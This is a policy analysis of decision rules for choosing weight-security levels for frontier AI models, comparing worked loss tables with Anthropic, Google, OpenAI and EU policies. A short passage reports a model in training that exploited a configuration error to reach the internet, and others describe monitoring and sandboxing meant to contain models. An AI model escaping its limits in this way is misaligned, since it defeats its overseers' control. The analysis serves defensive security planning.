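Gustafsson (2022), in *Decisions under Ignorance and the Individuation of States of Nature*, argues that this is a problem for every plausible rule for choosing without probabilities. His proof uses scores, where higher is better. One option scores 2 in the first outcome and 1 in the second, and another scores 1 and 2. Someone who knows nothing about the outcomes should rate these options equally. Splitting the second outcome in two changes the scores to 2, 1, 1 and 1, 2, 2. If splitting makes no difference, the options are still equal.

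Suppose a third option scores 2, 2, 1. These are the second option's scores with two of them swapped, so the second and third options are also equal, and the third must therefore equal the first. But the third is better than the first in the middle outcome and no worse in the others, so it ought to rank higher. A rule can avoid this contradiction only by giving up one of the principles that led to it. Maximin and minimax regret both rate the first and third options equally, so the second step of the procedure should remove options like the first.

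As one remedy, Gustafsson considers treating two outcomes as distinct only if some possible option would have different results in them. He expects this to produce an enormous number of outcomes, because someone could think of such an option for almost any way of dividing an outcome. The developer could instead compare only the options on its list, and merge the two kinds of C because they have the same losses at every level. But adding an option could separate them again, so the ranking would depend on the list of options, as it does under minimax regret.

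The axioms used to justify maximin also don't always single it out. *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent* (Puppe and Schlag, 2006) shows that when every possible result in a bad outcome is worse than every possible result in a good one, a rule that ignores the bad outcome can satisfy the same axioms. The worked table looks like such a case, since the losses are at least $80 billion in C and at most $62 billion in A and B. Ignoring C and applying maximin to A and B would select SL3.

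If the possible results overlap, a slightly stronger set of axioms singles out maximin again. An option to postpone the run creates an overlap here, because postponing loses $50 billion in every outcome. Without an overlap, a developer needs another reason to concentrate on C, such as the size of the harm.

Counting the axioms each rule satisfies isn't a good way to choose between them, because the axioms aren't equally important. TU Delft's *Games Against Nature* (2010), a set of lecture slides, treats the condition on new options as particularly important, the one on unavoidable losses as less so, and the one on divided outcomes as not important at all. On that basis it favours equal probabilities. For weight security the order should probably be different. A developer can fix its list of options and outcomes before calculating, which limits the damage when a rule fails the conditions on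 new options or divided outcomes. It can't remove unavoidable losses, and they have no bearing on which level to choose, so maximin's failure to ignore them is harder to excuse. The equal-probabilities rule has a further problem, since it treats C as being as likely as A, which few developers would accept.

### Looking for acceptable results

Another approach is to look for a level that does acceptably well under many different assumptions, rather than the best level. Researchers at RAND developed a method for this, called robust decision making, around 2000. A computer model runs a decision thousands of times with different inputs, and an algorithm then identifies the conditions under which each option fails. Its developers present it as a way to reduce a complicated problem to a few trade-offs for people to judge.

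*Tough enough?* (Mogensen and Thorstad, 2020) describes an application to climate policy, in which Robalino and Lempert compared a carbon tax, a subsidy for new technology and a combination of the two. They used a search algorithm to pick 1,611 sets of inputs to represent a much larger number of possible futures, built scenarios from these sets, and measured each policy's regret across the scenarios. The combination could do better than the tax alone if people had different preferences and either the technology brought increasing returns to scale or people could learn about it by adopting it. The final stage of the method is to search the remaining futures for counterexamples.

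People who use the method often recommend *robust satisficing*, choosing the option that gives satisfactory results in the widest range of scenarios. Mogensen and Thorstad trace its appeal to the worry that the best option under one forecast could be disastrous under another that the evidence doesn't exclude. Judging each option by its worst forecast instead would let a single extreme forecast outweigh all the moderate ones.

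The worked example can show how satisficing differs from looking for the best level. Leave out SL5, keep B at 9 per cent, and combine three chances of C (0.5, 2 and 5 per cent) with three amounts of damage in C ($100 billion, $400 billion and $1.6 trillion). The table shows in how many of these nine invented scenarios each level has the lowest expected loss, and in how many its expected loss stays within three possible limits:

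| Level | Lowest loss | Within $5 billion | Within $15 billion | Within $25 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL2 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 7 |
| SL3 | **6** | **4** | 7 | 8 |
| SL4 | 3 | 0 | **8** | **9** |

SL3 is most often the best level, but SL4 is more often acceptable if the developer can tolerate an expected loss of $15 billion. A limit of $5 billion rules out SL4 because SL4 protection alone costs $6 billion. A stricter limit can therefore lead to weaker security, and the method doesn't specify what the limit should be.

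Mogensen and Thorstad also object that counting scenarios may bring probabilities back in. Finding a level acceptable in eight scenarios out of nine matters only if the scenarios deserve similar weight, which looks a lot like calling them equally likely. They suggest a reply for sets of forecasts. If the evidence is too poor to make any single forecast correct, the forecasts aren't rival possibilities, and a weight on them isn't a probability. They are unsure how persuasive this reply is, and it doesn't work for training outcomes, since exactly one of those will occur.

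The objection matters little in the worked example. With any limit above about $9 billion, SL4 is acceptable whenever SL3 is, regardless of the chance of C or the damage in C. The developer can then prefer SL4 without weighting the scenarios. This won't always happen, but checking for it first may avoid an argument about weights.

They also compare satisficing with approval voting, in which voters can support every candidate they find acceptable. Suppose SL4 is the best level in 60 scenarios and SL3 in 40. If engineers propose two slightly different designs for SL4 and each is best in 30, SL3 becomes the option that is best in the most scenarios. Counting the scenarios in which each option is acceptable avoids this, because both designs can be acceptable in the same scenario.

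This protection depends on a fixed limit, such as $15 billion. Users of robust decision making usually define an acceptable result as one with small regret, so adding an option can still change the choice. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed limit for another reason. If the climate made the Earth uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, regret would be zero, but the result would still be a catastrophe. Likewise, the theft of a model that can automate AI research could be a catastrophe even if the strongest available security level could not have prevented it.

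A satisfactory option may also be worse than another satisfactory option in every scenario, so a developer should remove such options first, as in the second step of the procedure. Doing so does not resolve what they consider the strongest obstacle. Approval voting may be better than counting first choices, but another voting method that doesn't require setting a limit may be better than both.

Mogensen and Thorstad note that robust decision making is too new to have a track record on long-term policy. In their 2026 review, Ziosi and colleagues found that robust decision making, cost-benefit analysis, decision trees and methods that weigh several criteria at once were all "largely untested" for frontier AI. They thought cost-benefit analysis in particular was a poor fit for safety decisions with high uncertainty, because it is hard to apply to harms that nobody can put a price on. A developer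 can use any of these methods to find weak points in its analysis, but can't cite a record of success to justify the security level it selects.

### Recording the choice and spotting a bad analysis

The record of the decision should let someone who disagrees with the chosen level identify the source of the disagreement. It should list the levels considered, when each could be ready, the definitions of the outcomes, the inputs with their ranges, the rule, the reason for using it, and the findings that would lead to a different level.

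For example, suppose a developer can't build SL5 in time, puts the chance of C between 0.5 and 5 per cent, and judges each level by its worst forecast. It selects SL4, and would change to SL3 if any of these happened:

- Firm quotes put SL4's cost above $9.4 billion.
- New evidence ruled out any chance of C above 2.8 per cent.
- Attempts to break in showed that a capable state would succeed at SL4 more than about 37 per cent of the time in C.

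Each finding needs a deadline, because a forecast can't save money on hardware the developer has already ordered. The developer also needs to decide who will check the findings.

An arbitrary worst case is one sign of a bad analysis. Deleting C makes both maximin and minimax regret select SL3, so an analyst who leaves it out should explain why. Adding an even worse outcome can be just as misleading. If the added outcome has $1 trillion of damage and a 90 per cent chance of theft at every level, maximin selects SL2, as it did with the earlier unavoidable loss, while minimax regret still selects SL4. Reviewers can ask why the list of outcomes stops where it does, and repeat the calculation with one more outcome and one fewer.

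Missing costs are harder to see than errors in the listed figures. If half of SL4's $6 billion cost were lost research time and the analyst counted only equipment, the cost would appear to be $3 billion, and the expected-loss rule would select SL4 instead of SL3. An analyst who ignored harm to people outside the company would err toward too little security. A reviewer should look for what the table omits as well as check its figures.

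The worst sign is that someone chose the rule after seeing which level it selects. With all four levels available, anyone who wants SL3, SL4 or SL5 can find a respectable rule that selects it. Koessler and colleagues argue that setting risk limits in advance can help prevent motivated reasoning about how much risk is acceptable, and the same applies to choosing a decision rule in advance. The developer should choose its rule before anyone fills in the loss table. If it later changes the rule, it should report which level the original rule selected.

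## Which rules the published defaults resemble

Anthropic, Google and OpenAI have published policies on protecting their most capable models. They don't name a decision rule, so any match with the rules in the previous sections is an interpretation. The security level a company chooses is weak evidence of which rule it follows, because several rules can select the same level. The company's reasons, and what it does when tests are inconclusive, are stronger evidence.

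The policies also work differently from the worked example, where the developer commits to one security level before training. Most set a baseline and raise it when a model reaches, or may have reached, a dangerous capability. Whether that is early enough depends on how long the stronger protection takes to build.

### Requiring evidence that weaker protection is enough

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3), although it had not shown that the model needed protections that strong. Anthropic's AI Safety Levels cover safeguards against misuse by customers as well as the security of the weights, so ASL-3 is not the same as RAND's SL3. Anthropic had released all its earlier models under ASL-2, which defends against opportunistic theft. For ASL-3 it added more than 100 security controls aimed mainly at sophisticated non-state attackers. For example, an employee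 needs a second person's approval to access the weights, and the company limits how fast data can leave the systems that hold them.

The relevant threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic scientific training make or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (Anthropic, 2025) reports that the company's previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, was far enough below this threshold to stay at ASL-2. Opus 4 did clearly better on some tests, and some outside testers said it performed qualitatively differently from any model they had tried. Anthropic had not established that Opus 4 crossed the threshold, but could no longer rule that out.

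Anthropic says its policy applies the higher standard when a model reaches a threshold, and also when the company has not yet determined that the model is sufficiently far below it. Because this rule requires proof of safety, Anthropic had to raise Opus 4's protection before it finished testing. A rule requiring proof of danger would have let the model stay at ASL-2 in the meantime. The difference matters most near a threshold, where Anthropic found that working out a model's status takes longer.

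The policy resembles the rule of judging each level by its worst credible forecast. The evidence did not rule out that Opus 4 was dangerous, so Anthropic protected it as if it were. Anthropic did not go as far as maximin, because it ruled out the need for ASL-4 instead of preparing for the worst outcome imaginable. But minimizing expected loss could have led to the same decision. In the worked example, SL3 has a lower expected loss than SL2 once the chance of outcome B reaches 1.8 per cent, even if outcome C is impossible. A developer with test results like those for Opus 4 would find it hard to defend a lower estimate of that chance.

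After releasing Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic decided to prepare the new protections for its next most advanced model, whether or not tests showed they were required. Part of the reason was practical, as it wanted to have them ready before they were needed and to start finding and fixing their faults. The loss table leaves out the benefit of finding faults early, but a developer could include it by lowering the expected cost of protecting later models.

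Anthropic decided to prepare ASL-3 protections before it had tested Opus 4, so the decision was close to a default set in advance. But it activated them only at launch, after training was over, and it kept the option of returning to ASL-2 if further tests showed that the model was below the threshold.

### The attackers that ASL-3 left out

ASL-3 security covered criminal hackers, terrorist organizations, corporate spies, and states using broad, untargeted methods. It excluded states that specifically target Anthropic and about ten non-state groups that have state-level resources and can develop new kinds of attack.

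Anthropic's ASL-3 standard also excluded "sophisticated insiders" from the attackers it had to stop. Anthropic defined them as people who have access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. Before a revision took effect on 14 May 2025, the only insiders the policy explicitly excluded were highly sophisticated ones working for a state. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop disgruntled employees in general, so a company could meet ASL-3 and still fall short of SL3.

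Anthropic left out the most capable states because it expected that Opus 4 would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. It thought insiders made little difference to the risk because relatively few employees could steal the weights. It argued that the danger came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, and that they were more likely to get one through a universal jailbreak, a way of wording requests that reliably defeats the safeguards, than through theft.

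The argument about states fits outcome B, where the harm comes from criminals and terrorists. It would fail for a model that was also useful to a state, for example in AI research. The argument about insiders is weaker. Having few possible thieves makes theft less likely but not less damaging, since a single employee who published the weights would give everyone a copy without safeguards.

### Weighing harm against the cost to innovation

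Google's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) comes closest to stating the reasoning behind a loss table. Google recommends a minimum security level for each of five dangerous capabilities and gives reasons for and against stronger protection. For three of the capabilities, it recommends "SL2+", its own level, which is RAND's SL2 plus measures against insiders and well-resourced non-state attackers.

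| Capability | Level | Reason for protection | Reason against going higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helps people with low to medium resources cause severe harm with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | SL2+ | Defences against some of these weapons are hard to build | The people it would help most are unlikely to be capable thieves |
| Helps with high-impact cyberattacks | SL2+ | Well-resourced states might want it | Automated defences and social adaptation can reduce the harm |
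| Manipulates beliefs and behaviour on a large scale | SL2+ | The harm could be severe | The harm builds more slowly, and society can defend itself |
| Has substantially accelerated AI development | SL3 | A thief could progress to more powerful models | The acceleration comes from whole systems, of which the weights are only a part |
| Can fully automate the work of Google's AI research teams at similar cost | SL4 | A thief could quickly reach far more powerful models | None that outweighs the danger |

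Google considers the quantities in the loss table: who would try to steal the model, how much damage they could do after society had responded, and what protection would cost. This resembles minimizing expected loss, but Google doesn't publish numbers, and it recommends a level for each capability instead of averaging over the capabilities a run might produce. A developer following these recommendations would still need to forecast the model's capabilities to choose a level before training.

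Under the invented figures for outcome B, SL4 is worth its extra cost over SL3 only if a theft would do more than $50 billion of damage. The assumed damage is $40 billion, which supports Google's view that very strong protection isn't warranted. But SL3 is worth its extra cost over SL2 if the damage would exceed about $3.3 billion, so Google's reasons would justify SL2 only if defenders could prevent more than 90 per cent of the assumed damage. SL2+ may provide much of the protection that SL2 lacks compared with SL3, since it adds protection against some of the attackers that SL3 is designed to stop.

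Google's choice of SL2+ for weapons-related capabilities is persuasive only if that level also stops groups that would pass a stolen model on. The people who would benefit most from the model need not steal it themselves, because a more capable group could sell them a copy or publish the weights.

For models that accelerate AI research, Google argues that stolen weights would be worth less without the software and working methods around them. With the theft probabilities assumed for outcome C, SL3 would be better than SL4 only if their absence reduced the damage from $400 billion to less than $12.5 billion. A model that accelerates research would do less harm than one that automates it, so the starting figure should be lower than $400 billion, but the lack of software and working methods would still have to reduce the damage greatly.

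Google reasons differently about full automation. It recommends exceptional security, even though this may have "substantial innovation costs", because theft could be catastrophic if nobody could defend against rapidly improving AI. That reasoning is closer to Gardiner's defence of maximin, which applies when one outcome is unacceptable and the sacrifice needed to avoid it is bearable. But Google goes no higher than SL4, the level that minimax regret selects in the worked example, whereas maximin selects SL5.

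### When rivals protect less

Anthropic and Google both make their strongest recommendations depend on what other companies do. This is a clearer change for Anthropic, which had previously committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (February 2026) turned SL4 from a requirement into a recommendation for the whole industry. The research organization GovAI notes in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the new policy also dropped the commitment to pause, but did not lower any protection Anthropic already had.

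Four revisions followed, up to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July. Its promises now look like this:

| Capability | What Anthropic plans whatever others do | What it recommends for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Helps people with basic training make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons | At least its existing ASL-3 protections | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
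| Replaces the scarce experts needed to develop new kinds | Protections at least as strong as ASL-3, covering more uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Automates or dramatically accelerates AI research | Ambitious security research, and close monitoring of its own AI development | Roughly SL4 |

Anthropic attributes the change to a collective action problem. If one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued, the companies with the weakest protection would set the pace of development, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier. Anthropic said this had not happened yet but was likely enough to prepare for.

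The worked example supports part of this argument. With the careless rival described earlier and a 9 per cent chance of B, SL4 has a lower expected loss than SL3 only if the chance of C is above about 14 per cent. The threshold is 2.8 per cent with no rival, and about 3.6 per cent if the rival moves to SL4. A developer that minimizes expected loss could therefore reasonably promise SL4 on the condition that others adopt it too.

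Anthropic has made two conditional promises of this kind. It will match or exceed the safeguards of competitors whose models can automate AI research, and delay its own work until it can, if it has strong evidence that all of them can show that catastrophic risk is contained. It will also delay if it has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor will follow soon. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether either condition applies. A developer that can't see its rivals' security may never have to keep such a promise.

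The argument is a better reason to refuse a pause than to refuse SL4. Once a developer has a model that can automate AI research, moving from SL2 to SL4 still prevents $48 billion of expected damage for $6 billion, even if a rival is careless. A low chance of C can justify choosing SL3 before training, but once tests have confirmed C, the rival's carelessness doesn't justify staying at SL3.

Version 3.4 also clarified what counts as automating AI research. A model crosses the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles, or seems about to, for reasons that plausibly include automation. The second test is not met if the overall pace stays constant, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI. Anthropic wants the threshold to mark the start of runaway improvement. That makes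 the second test a poor trigger for weight security, since a model that sustains progress at one company could be just as useful to a thief.

Google makes a broader exception. It will continue developing or releasing a model that has reached a dangerous capability if the weights have the recommended protection, or if it judges the existing protection adequate for another reason. One such reason is that the protection matches or exceeds what others apply to models with similar capabilities. Google reasons that securing one model does little good if a thief can get an equivalent elsewhere, and says its recommendations will work only if the entire field adopts them.

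But matching a rival is the wrong test. In the example above, a developer at SL2 matches its careless rival, yet moving to SL4 would still prevent far more expected damage than it would cost. The exception could also keep protection low throughout the industry, because two companies at SL2 could each cite the other as a reason to stay there. Google doesn't say that matching a rival is always sufficient, so it could avoid this by also considering how much harm stronger protection would still prevent.

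### Raising protection during training

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two main thresholds, High and Critical. A model that reaches High needs sufficient safeguards before release, while one that reaches Critical needs them during development, even if the company never plans to release it. The Critical threshold therefore covers theft and other dangers that arise before launch.

In August 2026, OpenAI applied its strictest safeguards to Astra, the model described in the first section, without waiting for a firm finding that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that some of Astra's training and testing already met the new requirements, but that a significant number of other tasks remained paused until engineers could move them to more secure systems, starting with safety research.

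As with Opus 4, failing to rule out a danger was enough to raise the level of protection. OpenAI applied the same principle on a smaller scale to its system for monitoring models for signs that they are breaking out of their limits. If staff can't show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert is a false alarm, they are expected to stop the activity. The monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing power used to run the monitored models, one of the few published figures for the resources a safeguard requires.

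OpenAI also paused reinforcement learning, a form of training that rewards successful results, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. On 18 August its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold, while it used smaller runs to check its safeguards and gather more evidence that its models behaved as intended. These delays resemble the option of postponing the run in the worked example. The stronger protection still came after the capability, so anyone who stole Astra before August would have faced the older controls.

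Most of these measures also address a danger other than theft. In its August account, OpenAI uses "security" mainly to mean limits on what a model can reach or affect, such as isolating it from the internet. Isolation can make theft harder by removing routes out of the network, but it does much less to stop a thief who has bribed an employee with access to the weights or got into the data centre.

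OpenAI tightened its approach again after 20 September, when a model in training exploited a configuration error to reach the internet. It halted training and testing of its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese news report. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, dated 28 September, OpenAI argued that developers should have to document the safety of any frontier reinforcement learning run before continuing it. Its stated aspiration is for this documentation to eventually amount to a safety case, a structured argument of the kind used in aviation.

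In October, OpenAI announced that it would train its most advanced models without access to the open internet (InfoCom, *Η OpenAI θα εκπαιδεύει τα προηγμένα μοντέλα της χωρίς πρόσβαση στο διαδίκτυο*, 2026). The models instead use simulated websites and stored copies of web pages. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes sandboxes (closed environments for running a model) as the main safeguard during research. IT之家 reports that OpenAI has placed several layers of isolation around the sandboxes and can stop a research task's output within 35 seconds of the order.

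This is a true default because it applies to a frontier run before anyone has tested the resulting model. OpenAI justified it by citing the current state of research on alignment, monitoring and network security, in effect saying that it can't yet rely on its other safeguards. That reasoning is again close to planning for the worst credible forecast. The stored web pages also make the precaution less restrictive, since the models can still practise tasks that involve searching the web.

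The new default doesn't show that the weights have SL4 or SL5 protection, because a model can train without internet access while researchers still connect to the data centre from outside. According to InfoCom, former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune that cutting data centres off completely would in effect mean moving research teams into them. He doubted that the security benefits would justify the burden for one company acting alone.

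### The European Union's security goal

Regulators could set a default that doesn't depend on a company's own thresholds. Developers can sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI to help show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Drafts of the Code named RAND's SL3 as a minimum, but the final version, from July 2025, leaves the level open. Each developer sets its own security goal by naming the attackers it intends to stop. These must include insiders and non-state outsiders, and the developer must consider its models' expected capabilities as well as their current ones.

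The security commitment applies throughout a model's life, including training, but a developer can delay some measures until the model's capabilities grow. The Code therefore requires a forecast but does not specify a rule for acting on it. Two developers with the same forecast could set different security goals if one minimizes expected loss and the other plans for the worst case.

The Act's main trigger is the amount of computing power used in training. Above a set threshold, the Act presumes that a model poses systemic risk. A developer can calculate this amount before the run, so the trigger is easier to apply in advance than a capability test, although computing power is a poor measure of danger, as Koessler and colleagues pointed out. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to explain how it meets its legal duties, relies on such thresholds, whereas its Preparedness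 Framework does not.

### Whether protection will arrive in time

The policies differ more in their timing than in the levels they name. In this table, the last column is an interpretation:

| Policy | Protection before testing | What raises it | Is protection in place before the capability? | Closest rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2025 | ASL-2 | Failure to show that the model is well below a threshold | Prepared early, activated at launch | Worst credible forecast |
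| Anthropic, 2026 | ASL-3 protections for its most powerful models | Reaching a threshold and, for delays, what rivals do | Not guaranteed for SL4 | Expected loss, allowing for rivals |
| Google, 2026 | Google's general security | Tests showing that a model is near or past a threshold | Only if the warning comes early enough | Expected loss, without published numbers |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Ordinary research controls | Failure to rule out Critical | No | Worst credible forecast |
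| OpenAI, since October 2026 | No live internet access for the most advanced training | Nothing: it applies from the start | Yes, for containing the model | Worst credible forecast |
| EU Code | The developer's own security goal | Current and expected capabilities | Depends on the developer's forecast | None specified |

Google sets alert thresholds, which should warn it that a model may reach a dangerous capability before the next full assessment. The warning has to leave at least enough time to build the protection. Building SL3 protection takes six to 12 months. At the faster rate that METR measured, models' time horizons would grow between about fourfold and 17-fold in that time. If a time horizon of 100 hours were dangerous, the alert would have to go off when models reached a time horizon of between about 6 and 24 hours.

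Google may find it hard to be ready even with such an alert, because it says it may wait until a model reaches a threshold to decide on specific measures. It says it can't always anticipate which measures will suit models beyond the current frontier. That is a reasonable basis for delaying software controls that engineers can add quickly, but not for delaying the specialized hardware orders or building design that SL4 and SL5 are likely to require.

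Anthropic's experience suggests that warning margins are hard to set. The first version of its policy called for tests that would leave room for a sixfold increase in scale before a model became dangerous. In 2024 Anthropic reported that some of its tests had not been designed to establish this margin, and that it could not predict one with confidence using its methods. By February 2026 Anthropic found it increasingly difficult to rule out that its latest model had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and the judgment had become more subjective than the company wanted.

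Anthropic's current schedule shows the same problem. In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of public goals that it doesn't treat as hard commitments, the company considers it plausible that its models could automate the work of large research teams "as soon as early 2027". Its main security goal is a broad set of improvements against theft and sabotage, and it aims to achieve a strong majority of them by 1 July 2027. If the early estimate is right, its models could have this capability several months before those improvements are in place.

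Arnold and Nevo had schedules like this in mind when they warned that protection may come too late. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger thezvi objects to the lack of firm limits. He argues that Anthropic promises to make a good case for safety but also decides what counts as a good case, which leaves almost no meaningful commitments about releasing models. Anthropic has since given its independent trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports. This makes the company's judgment easier to challenge, but Anthropic still makes the final decision.

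Anthropic defends its schedule mainly by arguing that stronger isolation may not be feasible in time. In May 2026 it doubted that it could move its work to isolated networks within one or two years, the period in which it thought powerful AI might arrive. *Previous goals*, Anthropic's archive of its targets, records that it postponed a study of extreme security from May to September so that staff could concentrate on broad improvements. Anthropic argued that security is only as strong as its weakest point, so fixing many ordinary faults would reduce risk more in the near term.

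This is a sensible choice for a developer that can't have SL5 in time, and it matches the first step of the procedure in the previous section, which removes levels that won't be ready. But a developer that removes SL5 for every new run and never starts building it will never have it ready. Anthropic has started some of the work SL5 requires. By October it had built prototype environments to test how much isolation would slow its work, and it planned to run some finished models in isolated systems soon. It had given less attention to the matching physical security. If Anthropic published the measured slowdown, other developers could use it to replace one of the least certain figures in their loss tables.
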